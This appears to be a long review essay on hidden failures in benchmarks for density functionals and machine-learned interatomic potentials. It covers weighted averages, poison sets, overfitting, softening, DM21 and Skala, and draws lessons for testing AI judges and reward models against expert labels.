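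GMTKN55 contains no solids, light-induced excitations or transition metals, so a functional's average error on it can't reveal failures in these areas. In 2019, Pedro Borlido and colleagues compared the band gaps that 12 functionals predicted for 472 solids with measured values. PBE was off by about 1 electronvolt on average, and the best functionals were off by about half that.

A density functional that does well on molecules can do badly on solids. GSCDB137 includes 34 clusters of ions arranged like small pieces of table salt. ωB97M-V and ωB97X-V do fairly well on these clusters, but Liang and Head-Gordon note that both greatly overestimate the band gaps of real solids. The clusters test a difference between total energies, whereas band gaps are usually calculated from orbital energies.

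In an influential 2004 study, Andreas Dreuw and Martin Head-Gordon examined charge-transfer excitations in a pair of linked pigments related to those in photosynthetic bacteria. A standard functional placed the lowest charge-transfer states more than 2 electronvolts too low, below the states that absorb visible light. The calculation therefore predicted that light would move an electron between the pigments much more easily than it does.

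The usual ranking of functionals can even reverse for molecules containing transition metals. *Comparison of the Performance of Density Functional Methods for the Description of Spin States and Binding Energies of Porphyrins* reports tests of 250 methods on ring-shaped molecules like the one in haemoglobin, with an iron, manganese or cobalt atom at the centre. Average errors were far above 1 kcal/mol. The paper recommends simpler functionals for comparing spin states and advises against double hybrids and range-separated hybrids, which include some of the most accurate functionals for ordinary organic molecules. Reliable reference energies for these metal-containing molecules are hard to obtain, so part of the apparent error may come from the references.

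GSCDB137 has nine sets with transition metals. On these sets, the best functionals are typically off by 1 to 3 kcal/mol for molecules with a metal bonded to organic groups, and by about 5 kcal/mol for several sets of bare metal atoms and very small molecules. Functionals with many fitted parameters have less of an advantage on these sets than on others. Liang and Head-Gordon suggest that fitting helps less outside the data that developers fitted to.

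### A score relative to the best hybrids

The errors in GSCDB137 vary enormously in size. Good hybrids are off by about 12 kcal/mol on one set of large artificial molecules and by 0.05 on different shapes of the same alkane. A plain average would depend almost entirely on the sets with large errors. For each set, Liang and Head-Gordon therefore take the second-, third- and fourth-lowest errors among the hybrids they tested, and they call the average of these three the standard error. They skip the lowest because its developers may have overfitted that functional to the set. The normalized error ratio (NER) of a functional is then

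$$\text{NER} = \frac{\text{the functional's error on the set}}{\text{the standard error of the set}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the functional is about as good as the best hybrids, and a ratio of 3 means that its errors are three times as large. The results for nine of the functionals are:

| Functional | Overall | Barriers | Electric fields | Frequencies | Between molecules | Transition metals |
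|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M(2) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| ωB97M-V | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| CF22D | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.98 | 2.86 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| ωB97X-V | 1.31 | 1.57 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| MN15-D3 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| B3LYP-D4 | 2.03 | 3.01 | 2.07 | 1.06 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| PBE0-D4 | 2.27 | 2.98 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 1.24 |
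| r2SCAN-D4 | 2.61 | 4.73 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 3.12 | 1.99 |
| PBE-D4 | 3.65 | 6.29 | 4.04 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 2.35 |

The overall figure averages all 137 sets, only 12 of which concern barriers. By comparison, 45 concern interactions between molecules and 44 concern thermochemistry, which covers reaction energies and basic properties. PBE-D4 therefore has an overall ratio of 3.65 even though its ratio for barriers is 6.29.

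CF22D is a more striking case. It started from the form of an older functional, MN15, and has more than fifty parameters fitted with machine learning. The overall ratio improved from 1.98 to 1.25, but the ratio for vibrational frequencies rose from 1.76 to 2.86, and the electric-field ratio also got worse. Frequencies are only one of the 137 sets, so they hardly affect the overall ratio. If CF22D's frequency errors were ten times larger, its overall ratio would be 1.44 and it would still rank fourth of the 29 functionals.

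Liang and Head-Gordon see this pattern as a sign that CF22D is overfitted to energies. They have the same concern about ωB97M-V, which does worse on electric fields than the simpler ωB97X-V. The evidence from electric fields is stronger than the evidence from frequencies because it comes from five sets. The frequency set covers only weakly bound pairs of molecules, and functionals rank differently on the vibrations of ordinary chemical bonds.

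Even a category average can hide a large failure. ωB97M-V has a respectable ratio of 1.30 for isomers, but it is off by about 11 kcal/mol on seven comparisons between different cages of 60 carbon atoms. B3LYP-D4, which Liang and Head-Gordon no longer recommend for energies, is off by about 2 kcal/mol on the same comparisons.

The ratio has its own weakness, because it makes a failure common to all hybrids look normal. The SIE4x4 set exposes delocalization error using charged pairs such as H₂⁺ at various distances. The standard error on this set is 9.2 kcal/mol. The functional r2SCAN-D4 is off by 18 kcal/mol, but its ratio is only 1.96, which is better than its overall figure. On small clusters of water around a fluoride ion, it is off by only 4 kcal/mol, but its ratio is 8.85. If testers scored AI judges relative to the best available judges, they would also have difficulty seeing a weakness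 that all the judges shared.

Liang and Head-Gordon learned more by sorting individual reactions by a suspected cause of error, spin contamination, in which the computed state mixes states with different total spin. This often happens when several arrangements of the electrons compete. The double hybrid revDSD-PBEP86-D4 had a smaller error than PBE0-D4 on 78 percent of the 5,447 reactions without spin contamination. It had the smaller error on 64 percent of the reactions where both calculations were contaminated, and on 38 percent of those where only the double hybrid was.

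The double hybrid has a much better overall ratio, 1.52 against 2.27, so someone who relied on that figure would choose the less accurate functional for most reactions in which only the double hybrid had spin contamination. A tester of AI evaluators would hope to find a similar feature of individual cases that shows when the usual ranking no longer holds. However, the percentages describe reactions already in the database, and a successful prediction for new reactions would be stronger evidence.

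### The dispute over weighted averages

Most users of GMTKN55 summarise its results in a different single figure, a weighted average called WTMAD-2:

$$\text{WTMAD-2} = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{1505}\cdot\frac{56.84}{\overline{|\Delta E|}_i}\cdot \text{MAD}_i$$

For each set $i$, $N_i$ is the number of entries, $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ is the average size of the reference energies and $\text{MAD}_i$ is the functional's average error. The constant 56.84 kcal/mol is the mean of $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ over the 55 sets. A set counts for more if it has many entries or small reference energies.

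Bryenton and Johnson found that this makes some sets nearly irrelevant. For typical functionals, a set of 76 barriers called BH76 contributes 10.26 percent of WTMAD-2, whereas IL16, a set of 16 pairs of oppositely charged ions, contributes 0.05 percent. The pairs are bound by 109 kcal/mol on average, so the formula gives their typical error of 0.59 kcal/mol very little weight. If that error grew tenfold, WTMAD-2 would rise by only 0.03. A developer could offset that rise by reducing the error on the BH76 barriers by 0.2 kcal/mol.

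Bryenton and Johnson's alternative, WTMAD-4, gives each set a fixed weight based on the errors of 19 well-behaved functionals, so that each set supplies roughly 1 to 3 percent of the total. They also adjusted the weights of eight sets by judgement, considering how representative each one was and how good its reference values were.

The functional XYG8 shows the danger of optimising an unevenly weighted average. Its developers chose its eight parameters to minimise WTMAD-2, and it ranks third among double hybrids by that measure but 16th by WTMAD-4. It does comparatively badly on several sets that have almost no weight in WTMAD-2, including doubly ionised molecules, and on some others, such as water clusters and artificial molecules.

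XYG8's fall in rank exaggerates the change, because its WTMAD-4 score is 2.54 and the double hybrids ranked fifth to tenth have scores of 2.50 to 2.52. Bryenton and Johnson put the uncertainty of such scores at 1 to 2 percent. It is more informative to compare XYG8 with SOS-DH24, one of the leaders. XYG8 is 3 percent better by WTMAD-2 but 10 percent worse by WTMAD-4. Fitting to GMTKN55 does not always have this effect, since DH24 was also fitted to the database and ranks first by both measures.

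Another result suggests the choice of average sometimes matters little. Gould, Chan and colleagues (2024) fitted a family of double hybrids with one to seven parameters to GMTKN55 in *Identifying and embedding transferability in data-driven representations of chemical space*. They minimised WTMAD-2 in some fits and the plain average error in others. Functionals fitted to one measure were at most 1 percent worse than the best possible on the other. But this test compares only overall averages, so it could miss a large loss of accuracy on a set with little weight in both.

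To give the sets more equal influence, WTMAD-4 assigns small weights to those on which typical functionals have large errors. An error of 1 kcal/mol counts 100 times as much for pairs of noble-gas atoms as for the charged pairs in SIE4x4. Delocalization error is a major problem for both SIE4x4 and barriers, but WTMAD-4 gives SIE4x4 half the influence it had in WTMAD-2 and reduces that of barriers from about 18 to 13 percent. These weights may be reasonable for ranking functionals for general use, but they make delocalization error harder to see. Bryenton and Johnson themselves warn that a low average does not guarantee good results on every set, and they advise users to examine the largest outliers.

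### Poison sets

Testing on all of GMTKN55 requires about 2,500 calculations, which led to two very different proposals for smaller sets. *'Diet GMTKN55' offers accelerated benchmarking through a representative subset approach* describes a computer search for subsets of 30, 100 or 150 entries that reproduce the ranking of functionals on the full database. Such a subset saves a great deal of computation, but it hides rare failures, as the full average does.

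Gould and Dale (2022), in *Poisoning density functional theory with benchmark sets of difficult systems*, instead collected the cases in GMTKN55 that are hardest for density functionals. They were concerned that good results on a large and varied database can give users a false sense of security. They made three "poison" sets of 30 reactions, limited to systems of up to 5, 10 and 20 atoms. The small systems also make the sets quick to run.

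Gould and Dale used the sets to examine how much Hartree–Fock exchange a functional should have. According to their supporting information, the 25 percent used in PBE0 is almost exactly the best share for the 10-atom and 20-atom sets as a whole. But when they looked for the share that would remove the error in each reaction separately, nearly all the answers were spread between −75 and 125 percent. Two reactions needed about −200 and 330 percent, and no share worked for another. The optimum of 25 percent is therefore a compromise between reactions that need opposite changes. The average error alone would suggest that PBE0 was well tuned, even though the individual results indicate that no single share can work for every reaction.

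Gould and colleagues later asked how much better a more flexible functional could do. Even when they fitted all seven parameters of their double hybrid directly to the 5-atom poison set, the error exceeded 7 kcal/mol for 24 percent of the reactions. For a similar collection of difficult transition-metal reactions, the figure was 53 percent. These failures come from the form of the functional, so more data of the same kind would not remove them.

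Poison sets are more useful for testing than for fitting. The double hybrids that Gould and colleagues fitted to difficult cases did poorly on ordinary organic chemistry. A poison set also depends on which functionals have already performed badly, and it can only contain cases already in its source database. If GMTKN55 had no large branched alkanes, for example, a poison set drawn from it would have none either.

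### Mindless molecules and overfitting

Martin Korth and Stefan Grimme introduced "mindless" molecules in 2009 to find failures that chemists would not think to look for. A computer program puts atoms together at random within set limits and relaxes the result into a stable shape. Few of these molecules look like anything a chemist would draw. GMTKN55 contains 43 of them with 16 atoms each, and the reference values are the energies of breaking them down into simpler substances.

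Some leading functionals do poorly on these molecules. ωB97X-V is one of the three best hybrids in GSCDB137, but its average error on the 43 molecules is 34 kcal/mol. PBE0-D4, which is much worse overall, is off by only 16. Bryenton and Johnson report 13.7 kcal/mol for a hybrid whose exchange and correlation formulas contain no parameters fitted to molecular energies. But CF22D is heavily fitted and is off by just 8.5, so heavy fitting does not always lead to failure. The reference energies average more than 400 kcal/mol, which makes an error of 34 about 8 percent, but few chemists would want to use a functional that was off by that much for a 16-atom molecule.

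Gould and colleagues also tested mindless molecules as data for fitting. They compared these 43 molecules with a "mindful" set of 48 reactions that chemists had chosen from two familiar types. Functionals fitted to the mindless set worked well on the mindful one, but functionals fitted to the mindful set had errors on the mindless one up to six times larger than the best possible. When they tested seven-parameter functionals on 140 atomisation energies, the average error was 6.9 kcal/mol after fitting to the mindless set and 57 kcal/mol after fitting to the mindful one. A functional fitted to the atomisation energies themselves had an average error of 2.6 kcal/mol.

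They conclude that chemists' intuition harmfully biases the choice of data. But the experiment does not fully separate this bias from the effect of the kind of energy involved. Breaking down a mindless molecule changes many bonds at once, as atomisation does, whereas the mindful reactions mostly rearrange a few. A random selection of ordinary reactions might therefore have done almost as badly as the mindful set.

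The number of parameters also mattered. A three-parameter functional fitted only to a small set of ionisation energies had an average error of 1.91 kcal/mol on all of GMTKN55, nearly as low as the 1.84 from fitting to the whole database. A seven-parameter functional fitted to the same ionisation energies performed poorly, because too many combinations of parameters could reproduce those energies.

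DM21, a neural-network functional with roughly half a million parameters, is a more extreme example. Its developers trained it on organic chemistry and some exact conditions. For several systems containing transition metals, including single atoms, the calculation never converges to a density. Users can see that the calculation has failed, unlike with most of the errors in GSCDB137.

### Better energies, worse densities

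In 2017 Michael Medvedev, Ivan Bushmarinov and colleagues reported that fitting functionals to energies may worsen the electron densities they give. The exact functional gives both the right energy and the right density, so functionals that approach it should improve on both. *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends in modern computational chemistry* (Nesmeyanov Institute, 2017) describes how the team used more than 100 functionals to compute the densities of atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons. Densities improved along with energies until the early 2000s. After that, a large share of new functionals gave worse densities than functionals from 1974. The least accurate functionals were either from before 1985 or had around 20 parameters that developers fitted to the energies and shapes of a few hundred molecules.

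Medvedev and colleagues concluded that functionals that give good energies from bad densities most likely have internal problems. If the good energies depend on errors cancelling, they may be less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, where the errors might not cancel in the same way. *Improving results by improving densities* provides a way to examine this by separating the error due to the functional itself from the error due to its inaccurate density. A comparable test for an LLM judge that marks mathematics solutions would be to ask it to identify the first wrong step. A judge that often rejected wrong solutions but picked the wrong step would be relying on something other than the mathematics.

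Kasper Kepp objected in a published comment that the atoms and ions were unusually small and dense, that Hartree–Fock theory already describes them well, and that no one had shown that the decline mattered for chemistry. Calculations of the energy needed to remove two electrons from an atom support part of this objection. Replacing one functional's density with another's changed the result by less than 1.5 kilojoules per mole (about 0.4 kcal/mol), which is well within chemical accuracy and small compared with the total energies of many electronvolts.

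Hait and Head-Gordon (2017) ran a broader test on 152 molecules and weakly bound complexes in *How accurate is density functional theory at predicting dipole moments?* A dipole moment measures how unevenly charge is distributed, so it depends directly on the density, although a wrong density can sometimes give the right value. They measured each error as a percentage of the reference value, or of 1 debye (a unit of dipole moment) where the reference value was smaller. The typical error was about 4 percent for double hybrids and 5 to 6 percent for many hybrids. ωB97M-V, a modern functional with fitted parameters, had a typical error of 5.7 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for B3LYP and 5.2 percent for PBE0. These results do not support a general decline.

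Some heavily fitted functionals had very large errors in the reference comparisons. MN12-L had a typical error of 53 percent and a worst error of 645 percent. Nearly all of the error came from the 71 of 152 systems in which the spin-up and spin-down electrons are distributed differently. Its typical error was 77 percent on those systems and 7.6 percent on the other 81, where it did slightly better than PBE.

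## Learned models of atomic energies tested outside their training data

Machine-learning interatomic potentials depend even more on their data than heavily fitted functionals such as CF22D, because they leave out the electrons altogether. Each is a neural network that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their energy. Most of them work out a contribution $E_i$ for each atom from its surroundings and add up the results:

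$$E = \sum_i E_i, \qquad \mathbf{f}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

The second equation gives the force on atom $i$, which is how steeply the energy falls as the atom moves. These networks need so little computation that researchers can use them to simulate millions of atoms. A universal potential covers nearly the whole periodic table, so users can apply it to a new material without further training.

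Developers usually train universal potentials on DFT results, often from PBE. DFT therefore supplies the reference values here, although it was the method under test in earlier sections. Kulik points out in *Putting Density Functional Theory to the Test with Machine Learning* that machine-learned models inherit the biases of their DFT training data. This means that comparing a network with PBE measures only the error the network adds.

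### Energies that are too low away from equilibrium

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three universal potentials: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. The training data for all three came from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations on crystals. Most of these data come from relaxations, in which a program starts with a roughly correct arrangement of atoms and moves them until the forces vanish. The data therefore contain many arrangements close to equilibrium and few with high energies. Deng and colleagues chose tests that involve the rarer kinds:

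| Test | Cases | Networks' results compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a crystal's surface | 147 surfaces | nearly all too low |
| Missing, extra or swapped atoms | about 130 defects | mostly too low |
| Mixing calcium oxide and magnesium oxide | many arrangements at several ratios | too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | too low for over 90% |
| Barrier to a magnesium ion moving through a crystal | about 470 paths | mostly too low |
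| Forces in hot or strained crystals | 1,000 compounds | too weak for over 90% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern softening. The networks get the energy about right where the atoms are at rest, but the energy they predict rises too slowly as the atoms move away. To measure the effect, they plotted each network's forces against the DFT forces and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means no softening. For the compound Li₂B₃PO₈, CHGNet's slope was 0.859, so its forces were typically about 14 percent too weak.

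Even MACE-MP-0, the most accurate of the three on the magnesium barriers, had an average error of 0.30 electronvolts. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted rate of movement by a factor of about 100,000.

Deng and colleagues attribute softening to the lack of high-energy atomic arrangements in the training data. This explains why the errors grow away from equilibrium, but it does not by itself explain why the predicted energy rises too slowly rather than too steeply. Results from other models provide some support for the explanation. Google DeepMind's GNoME potential showed strong softening when its developers trained it on M3GNet's data, and less after they expanded the data to 89 million structures. A version of M3GNet with better-chosen training data also softened less. However, a larger version of CHGNet softened less too, so the data may not be the only cause.

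### Correcting the error with one calculation

If every force is too weak by the same factor, a single multiplier should correct them all. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energy by a constant $c$, which multiplies every force by $c$. They left the rest of the network unchanged and chose $c$ using a DFT calculation on one high-energy arrangement of Li₂B₃PO₈. On other arrangements of the same compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965.

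The average force error fell much less, from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström, or about 13 percent. Deng and colleagues estimate that correcting the slope for each of the 1,000 compounds would reduce the average error by about 15 percent, so most of that error is not softening. Removing the softening is still worthwhile, because a barrier that is always too low biases every prediction that depends on it. Retraining the whole network on ten arrangements instead reduced the force error to 0.125.

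### Vibrations and a misleading leaderboard

The atoms in a crystal vibrate in collective patterns called phonons. Their frequencies depend on how sharply the energy curves around its minimum, so a network can give accurate energies and forces near equilibrium and still get the phonons wrong. In *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (2025), Loew, Sun and colleagues tested seven networks on about 10,000 semiconductors. The existing reference data came from another functional, PBEsol, so they recalculated it with PBE to match the networks' training data.

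The table compares the results with each model's rank at the time on Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard for predicting which crystals are stable. It gives frequencies as temperatures, and most of these crystals have a highest frequency between 500 and 2,000 kelvin. The last column covers the crystals that are stable against small distortions in PBE and gives the share that the network also predicted to be stable.

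| Potential | Leaderboard rank | Volume error (Å³ per atom) | Error in highest frequency (K) | Stable crystals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eqV2-M | 1 | 0.08 | 780 | 7% |
| ORB | 2 | 0.08 | 291 | 15% |
| MatterSim | 3 | 0.24 | 17 | 95% |
| SevenNet-0 | 8 | 0.28 | 40 | 81% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 10 | 0.39 | 61 | 95% |
| CHGNet | 11 | 0.52 | 89 | 77% |
| M3GNet | 12 | 0.52 | 98 | 87% |

The bottom four models learned mainly from relaxations, and all four typically predicted frequencies that were too low. MatterSim's training data also included atomic arrangements far from equilibrium, simulated at temperatures of up to 5,000 kelvin. MatterSim's errors were small and centred on zero, although it uses much the same architecture as M3GNet.

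The two highest-ranked models failed for a different reason. They output the forces separately instead of deriving them from the energy, so the forces and energy may not agree. Because a phonon calculation moves an atom very slightly and measures how the forces change, small inconsistencies in the forces can dominate the result. eqV2-M had this problem even though its training data included many arrangements far from equilibrium. Someone who knew only how developers had sampled the data would have predicted the softening of the bottom four models but missed the much larger errors of the top two.

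### Newer potentials

Later training sets contain many more high-energy arrangements. OMat24, released in 2024, has about 118 million structures, including crystals with randomly displaced atoms and snapshots from simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin. *ILMlip* (2026) introduces a family of potentials and describes training on 110.6 million structures, including data from OMat24.

In *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?*, Guo, Gui and Wang (2026) examined whether such data help. They calculated 44 barriers for lithium and sodium ions moving through battery electrodes. Networks trained only on Materials Project relaxations still consistently underestimated the barriers. The version of MACE trained only on these relaxations had an average error of 0.312 electronvolts. The error fell to 0.148 for a version also trained on sAlex, a set of 10.4 million structures, and to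 0.089 for a version trained on OMat24. Guo and colleagues put the uncertainty of DFT itself at about 0.1 electronvolts.

Nearly three quarters of that improvement came with sAlex, which also consists of structures from relaxations. A wider range of materials may therefore have helped at least as much as high-energy arrangements. The design of the network mattered too. When trained on Materials Project data and the larger collection from which sAlex was drawn, Orb-v2 had an error of 0.348 electronvolts, while versions of its successor, Orb-v3, had errors of 0.075 to 0.111. Adding OMat24 hardly improved Orb-v3. Versions of Orb-v3 that output forces separately, the design that did poorly on phonons, were slightly better on barriers than the others.

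Softening can persist even with very large training sets. In *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential*, Tuzhykov, Soloviev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of SevenNet-Omni, which was trained on 250 million structures from 15 datasets. They removed one or two carbon atoms at various places in coronene, a small fragment of graphene with hydrogen atoms around its edge. For all 28 resulting structures, the network predicted a lower energy for creating the defect than PBE did.

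Tuzhykov and colleagues asked whether the error would grow as more carbon–hydrogen bonds broke at the edge, and it did. With one carbon atom missing, the average shortfall was 0.30 electronvolts when no such bond was broken and 0.74 when one was. With two missing, it was 0.65 with no broken bonds, 0.86 with one and 1.11 with two. When a bond was rotated, which leaves every atom with the same number of neighbours, the average energies differed by only 0.01. The groups with broken bonds contain just two to four structures each, all from a single molecule, so the trend needs testing in other molecules.

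No single multiplier could correct these errors, so calibrating the network on one kind of defect would give wrong energies for another. The energies for rotated bonds need almost no change, while those for two missing atoms with no broken edge bonds need to be about 2.3 times as large.

PBE probably has an error in the same direction. Tuzhykov and colleagues cite more accurate calculations indicating that standard DFT methods underestimate the energy of removing an atom from graphene by about 1 electronvolt on average. If the same is true of coronene, the network's underestimate adds to PBE's.

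### DM21 and the dispute over fractional electrons

A learned functional replaces much less of the physics than a learned potential does, because the network supplies only $E_{xc}$. It can be trained on coupled-cluster calculations, so it need not inherit the errors of older functionals.

A learned functional can still repeat those errors. *Grad DFT* (2023) describes a neural functional that made the energy too low when H₂⁺ was pulled apart and too high for H₂ and N₂. Hand-designed functionals make the same errors, known as delocalization error and static correlation error. The errors therefore carried over to a very different kind of formula, which is necessary if a list of known errors is to be useful for more than one model.

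DeepMind designed its 2021 functional DM21 to remove both errors. Its training data represented two exact conditions, for fractional charge and fractional spin, with examples such as a hydrogen atom with half an electron. *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022) reports that DM21 correctly describes how H₂⁺, H₂ and N₂ pull apart, and praises its "impressive generalization". DeepMind also trained a version, DM21m, the same way but without the fractional systems. DM21m did far worse on BBB, a set of stretched two-atom molecules, so the fractional examples clearly made the difference.

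*Scientists doubt that DeepMind's AI is as good for fractional-charge systems* (2022), a press release, reports that Igor Gerasimov, Michael Medvedev and colleagues questioned whether this was generalization. Fully stretched H₂⁺ is equivalent to two hydrogen atoms with half an electron each, and DM21's training data included such atoms. A network could memorise their energies and score well on BBB without getting other cases of delocalized electrons right. The critics thought only DM21's good results on SIE4x4, the set of charged pairs, might be reliable evidence of generalization, but its errors on that set also grew with distance.

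*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, notes that the critics put the overlap between a key test set and the training data at roughly 50 percent, and that DM21's developers dispute the critics' conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) reports that the developers replied, in part, that DM21 differs from the limit of infinite separation. If so, memorising isolated atoms would not fully account for its results. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025) describes the overlap between DM21's training and test data as seemingly small. The two descriptions of the overlap may refer to different things, because a stretched molecule can be absent from the training data while both of its separated atoms are present.

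The critics are right that BBB is weak evidence, since the theory implies that its most stretched molecules are equivalent to the training examples. [10]annulene would be a harder test, because its delocalization error does not depend on stretching a bond. *Position* reports that DM21's energy also changes unevenly as atoms move, which can make the search for a molecule's shape fail, especially far from equilibrium.

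### Skala

Microsoft's Skala relies more on a large quantity of accurate data. Luise and colleagues report that the current version, Skala-1.1, has a weighted average error (WTMAD-2) of 2.80 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V and 3.97 for DM21. On 32 of the 55 sets, Skala is the most accurate of the eight functionals in their main comparison. They removed any molecule with more than two atoms from the training data if its pattern of bonds matched one in GMTKN55, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

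Skala's strengths and weaknesses partly follow its training data. Its average error on the 43 mindless molecules is 2.6 kcal/mol, compared with 14.5 for ωB97M-V, but its training data included other mindless molecules. Its training set of atomisation energies contains only single-reference molecules. On 183 such molecules in a separate test, its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol. Adding 17 molecules with several competing arrangements of electrons raises the average to 1.23, which implies an average error of about 4.6 on those 17. Such molecules are hard for most functionals, so missing training data may not fully explain the larger error. Skala is also off by 12.7 kcal/mol on SIE4x4, worse than the best hybrids.

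Molecular shapes provide clearer evidence about the data. When Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on equilibrium structures and reaction paths, it predicted shapes no better than a gradient-corrected functional. They then added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, with accurate values for the energy needed to distort them, and Skala predicted shapes at least as well as the best hybrids. As with the potentials, too many of the original examples were at energy minima, and adding higher-energy examples from around the minima largely solved the problem.

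Skala had no solids in its training data. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several kinds. For 13 forms of ice, the average error in the energy holding the molecules together was only about 0.3 kcal/mol. Ice consists of intact water molecules, so it is fairly close to the training data. For ten solids with continuous networks of bonds or ions, such as silicon and magnesium oxide, Skala underestimated the spacing of the repeating cells every time, by about 1.6 percent on average.

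Pototschnig and colleagues suggest that the lack of solids in Skala's training data may have contributed to the errors, along with technical settings and the dispersion correction. But Skala's band gaps were fairly accurate. Their average error was 0.43 electronvolts, compared with 1.18 for PBE, on 15 materials, many of them the same type of solid. The lack of solids in training was a good reason to test Skala on them, but nobody could tell from it which properties would be wrong.

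Skala also has a systematic error that most benchmarks would miss. *XC100* (2026) compares the exchange-correlation energy itself with reference values for atoms and molecules, and finds Skala's errors are mostly positive. Luise and colleagues trained Skala on energy differences, in which an error common to both sides cancels. Reward models also learn only from differences, so the usual tests would not reveal a similar offset in their scores. Such an offset matters only when someone compares scores across prompts or sets a fixed threshold for passing.

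Skala's developers plan for each release to replace the last. *ROSE* (2026), which introduces a newer learned functional, compares Skala-1.0 and Skala-1.1 on four sets of experimental data. The average error fell slightly with the update, from 2.34 to 2.30 kcal/mol, but the error rose on two of the sets. The paper's own functional had an average error of 1.98 kcal/mol. An update to an AI judge could likewise lower its average error while making the judge less accurate on some types of case.

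### Training data as a guide to testing AI evaluators

For the interatomic potentials, knowing how developers had sampled the training data was enough to predict where errors would be large, and often their direction. These predictions held for different ions, newer networks and a molecule that earlier tests had not covered. Knowing the sampling did not predict the size of the errors well, and it did not reveal failures caused by the network's design. A tester could therefore use the training data to decide where to collect reference values, but would still need those values to measure the errors.

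The developers of a reward model also sample their data unevenly, collecting answers from particular models to particular prompts for people to compare. A tester could look for kinds of answers that are rare in the data, such as proofs much better than any those models could write. But atoms have a natural measure of distance from the training data, because energies and forces rise away from equilibrium, while text has no agreed equivalent. There is also no obvious reason why a reward model should consistently underrate unfamiliar answers rather than overrate them.

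Correcting the errors would be harder too, because one more expert label on an essay might reflect only that expert's taste, while Deng and colleagues could run one more DFT calculation and get the same kind of reference value as in the training data. Even the first step is difficult for LLM judges, since their developers rarely publish the training data, which may include much of the public internet. Reward models trained on public preference data are the closest match to the potentials, because testers can check which kinds of answers are rare in that data and predict the errors before measuring them.

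## AI judges compared with expert labels

Researchers have compared AI judges with human experts on legal questions, news summaries, stories and research plans, among other things. Agreement ranges from about 90 percent to no better than chance. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the judge can check an output against a correct answer, a source document or only its own knowledge.

### Marking against a known answer

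LLM judges do best when their instructions contain the correct answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark answers, giving it both the correct answer and a known wrong one for comparison. Two of the researchers also marked 235 of these answers. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2 percent and with the other on 86.0 percent, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7 percent.

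The remaining errors can be systematic. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human markers on questions about legislation, each of which has an official answer. The judge and the markers agreed on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8 percent that the markers accepted, and accepted 0.9 percent that the markers rejected. GPT-4o therefore got 62 percent right according to the judge and 72 percent according to the markers, and marking more answers would not close that gap. The judge was sometimes too strict with answers that were consistent with the facts but left out some detail.

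AI judges also had trouble with incomplete answers in *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), in which a person and several models graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the person's grade 68.7 percent of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched it 54.2 percent of the time. If confusing "correct" with "incomplete" is not counted as a disagreement, the rates rise to 83.9 and 84.4 percent, so the larger model's advantage came entirely from telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

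Some measures of agreement don't detect errors that all go in one direction. *SciEx* (2024) reports that strong models graded science exams reliably, despite being far from perfect at solving them. It bases this on a high correlation between the models' grades and the experts' grades. But a judge that gave every exam ten points more than the experts did would have a perfect correlation. The choice of answers can also hide errors. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a test of an LLM judge on law exam answers that human examiners had already marked, all from candidates who had passed. Such a test would reveal that a judge was too harsh on good answers, but might not reveal that it was too lenient on bad ones.

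### Questions the judge cannot answer

Without a reference answer, an AI judge has to work out whether an answer is right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala indicating that judges in this position tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors, cites JudgeBench, a benchmark on which GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance at comparing responses that required objective reasoning.

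Removing the reference may therefore change the direction of the error as well as its size. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* had an official answer and was too strict, whereas judges without one tend to be too lenient. One likely reason is that a judge usually accepts mistakes it would have made itself. But these studies used different questions and judges. A cleaner experiment would have one judge mark the same answers with and without the reference. The reference would also need to be complete, because judges that rely on it alone give low scores to correct answers it omits, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out.

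This regime depends on the judge as much as on the question. A problem GPT-4o could not solve may be easy for a current model, so a list of hard problems soon goes out of date. A rule such as "distrust the verdict if the judge cannot solve the problem" might last longer. Researchers could check the rule on a reference set by having the judge attempt each problem before marking answers to it. The exam results in *SciEx* are a reason not to expect too much of this rule, though the models there often had a reference answer or examples.

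### When the judge does not see the source

Some errors cannot be seen in the output alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to tell. An LLM judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it objected that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

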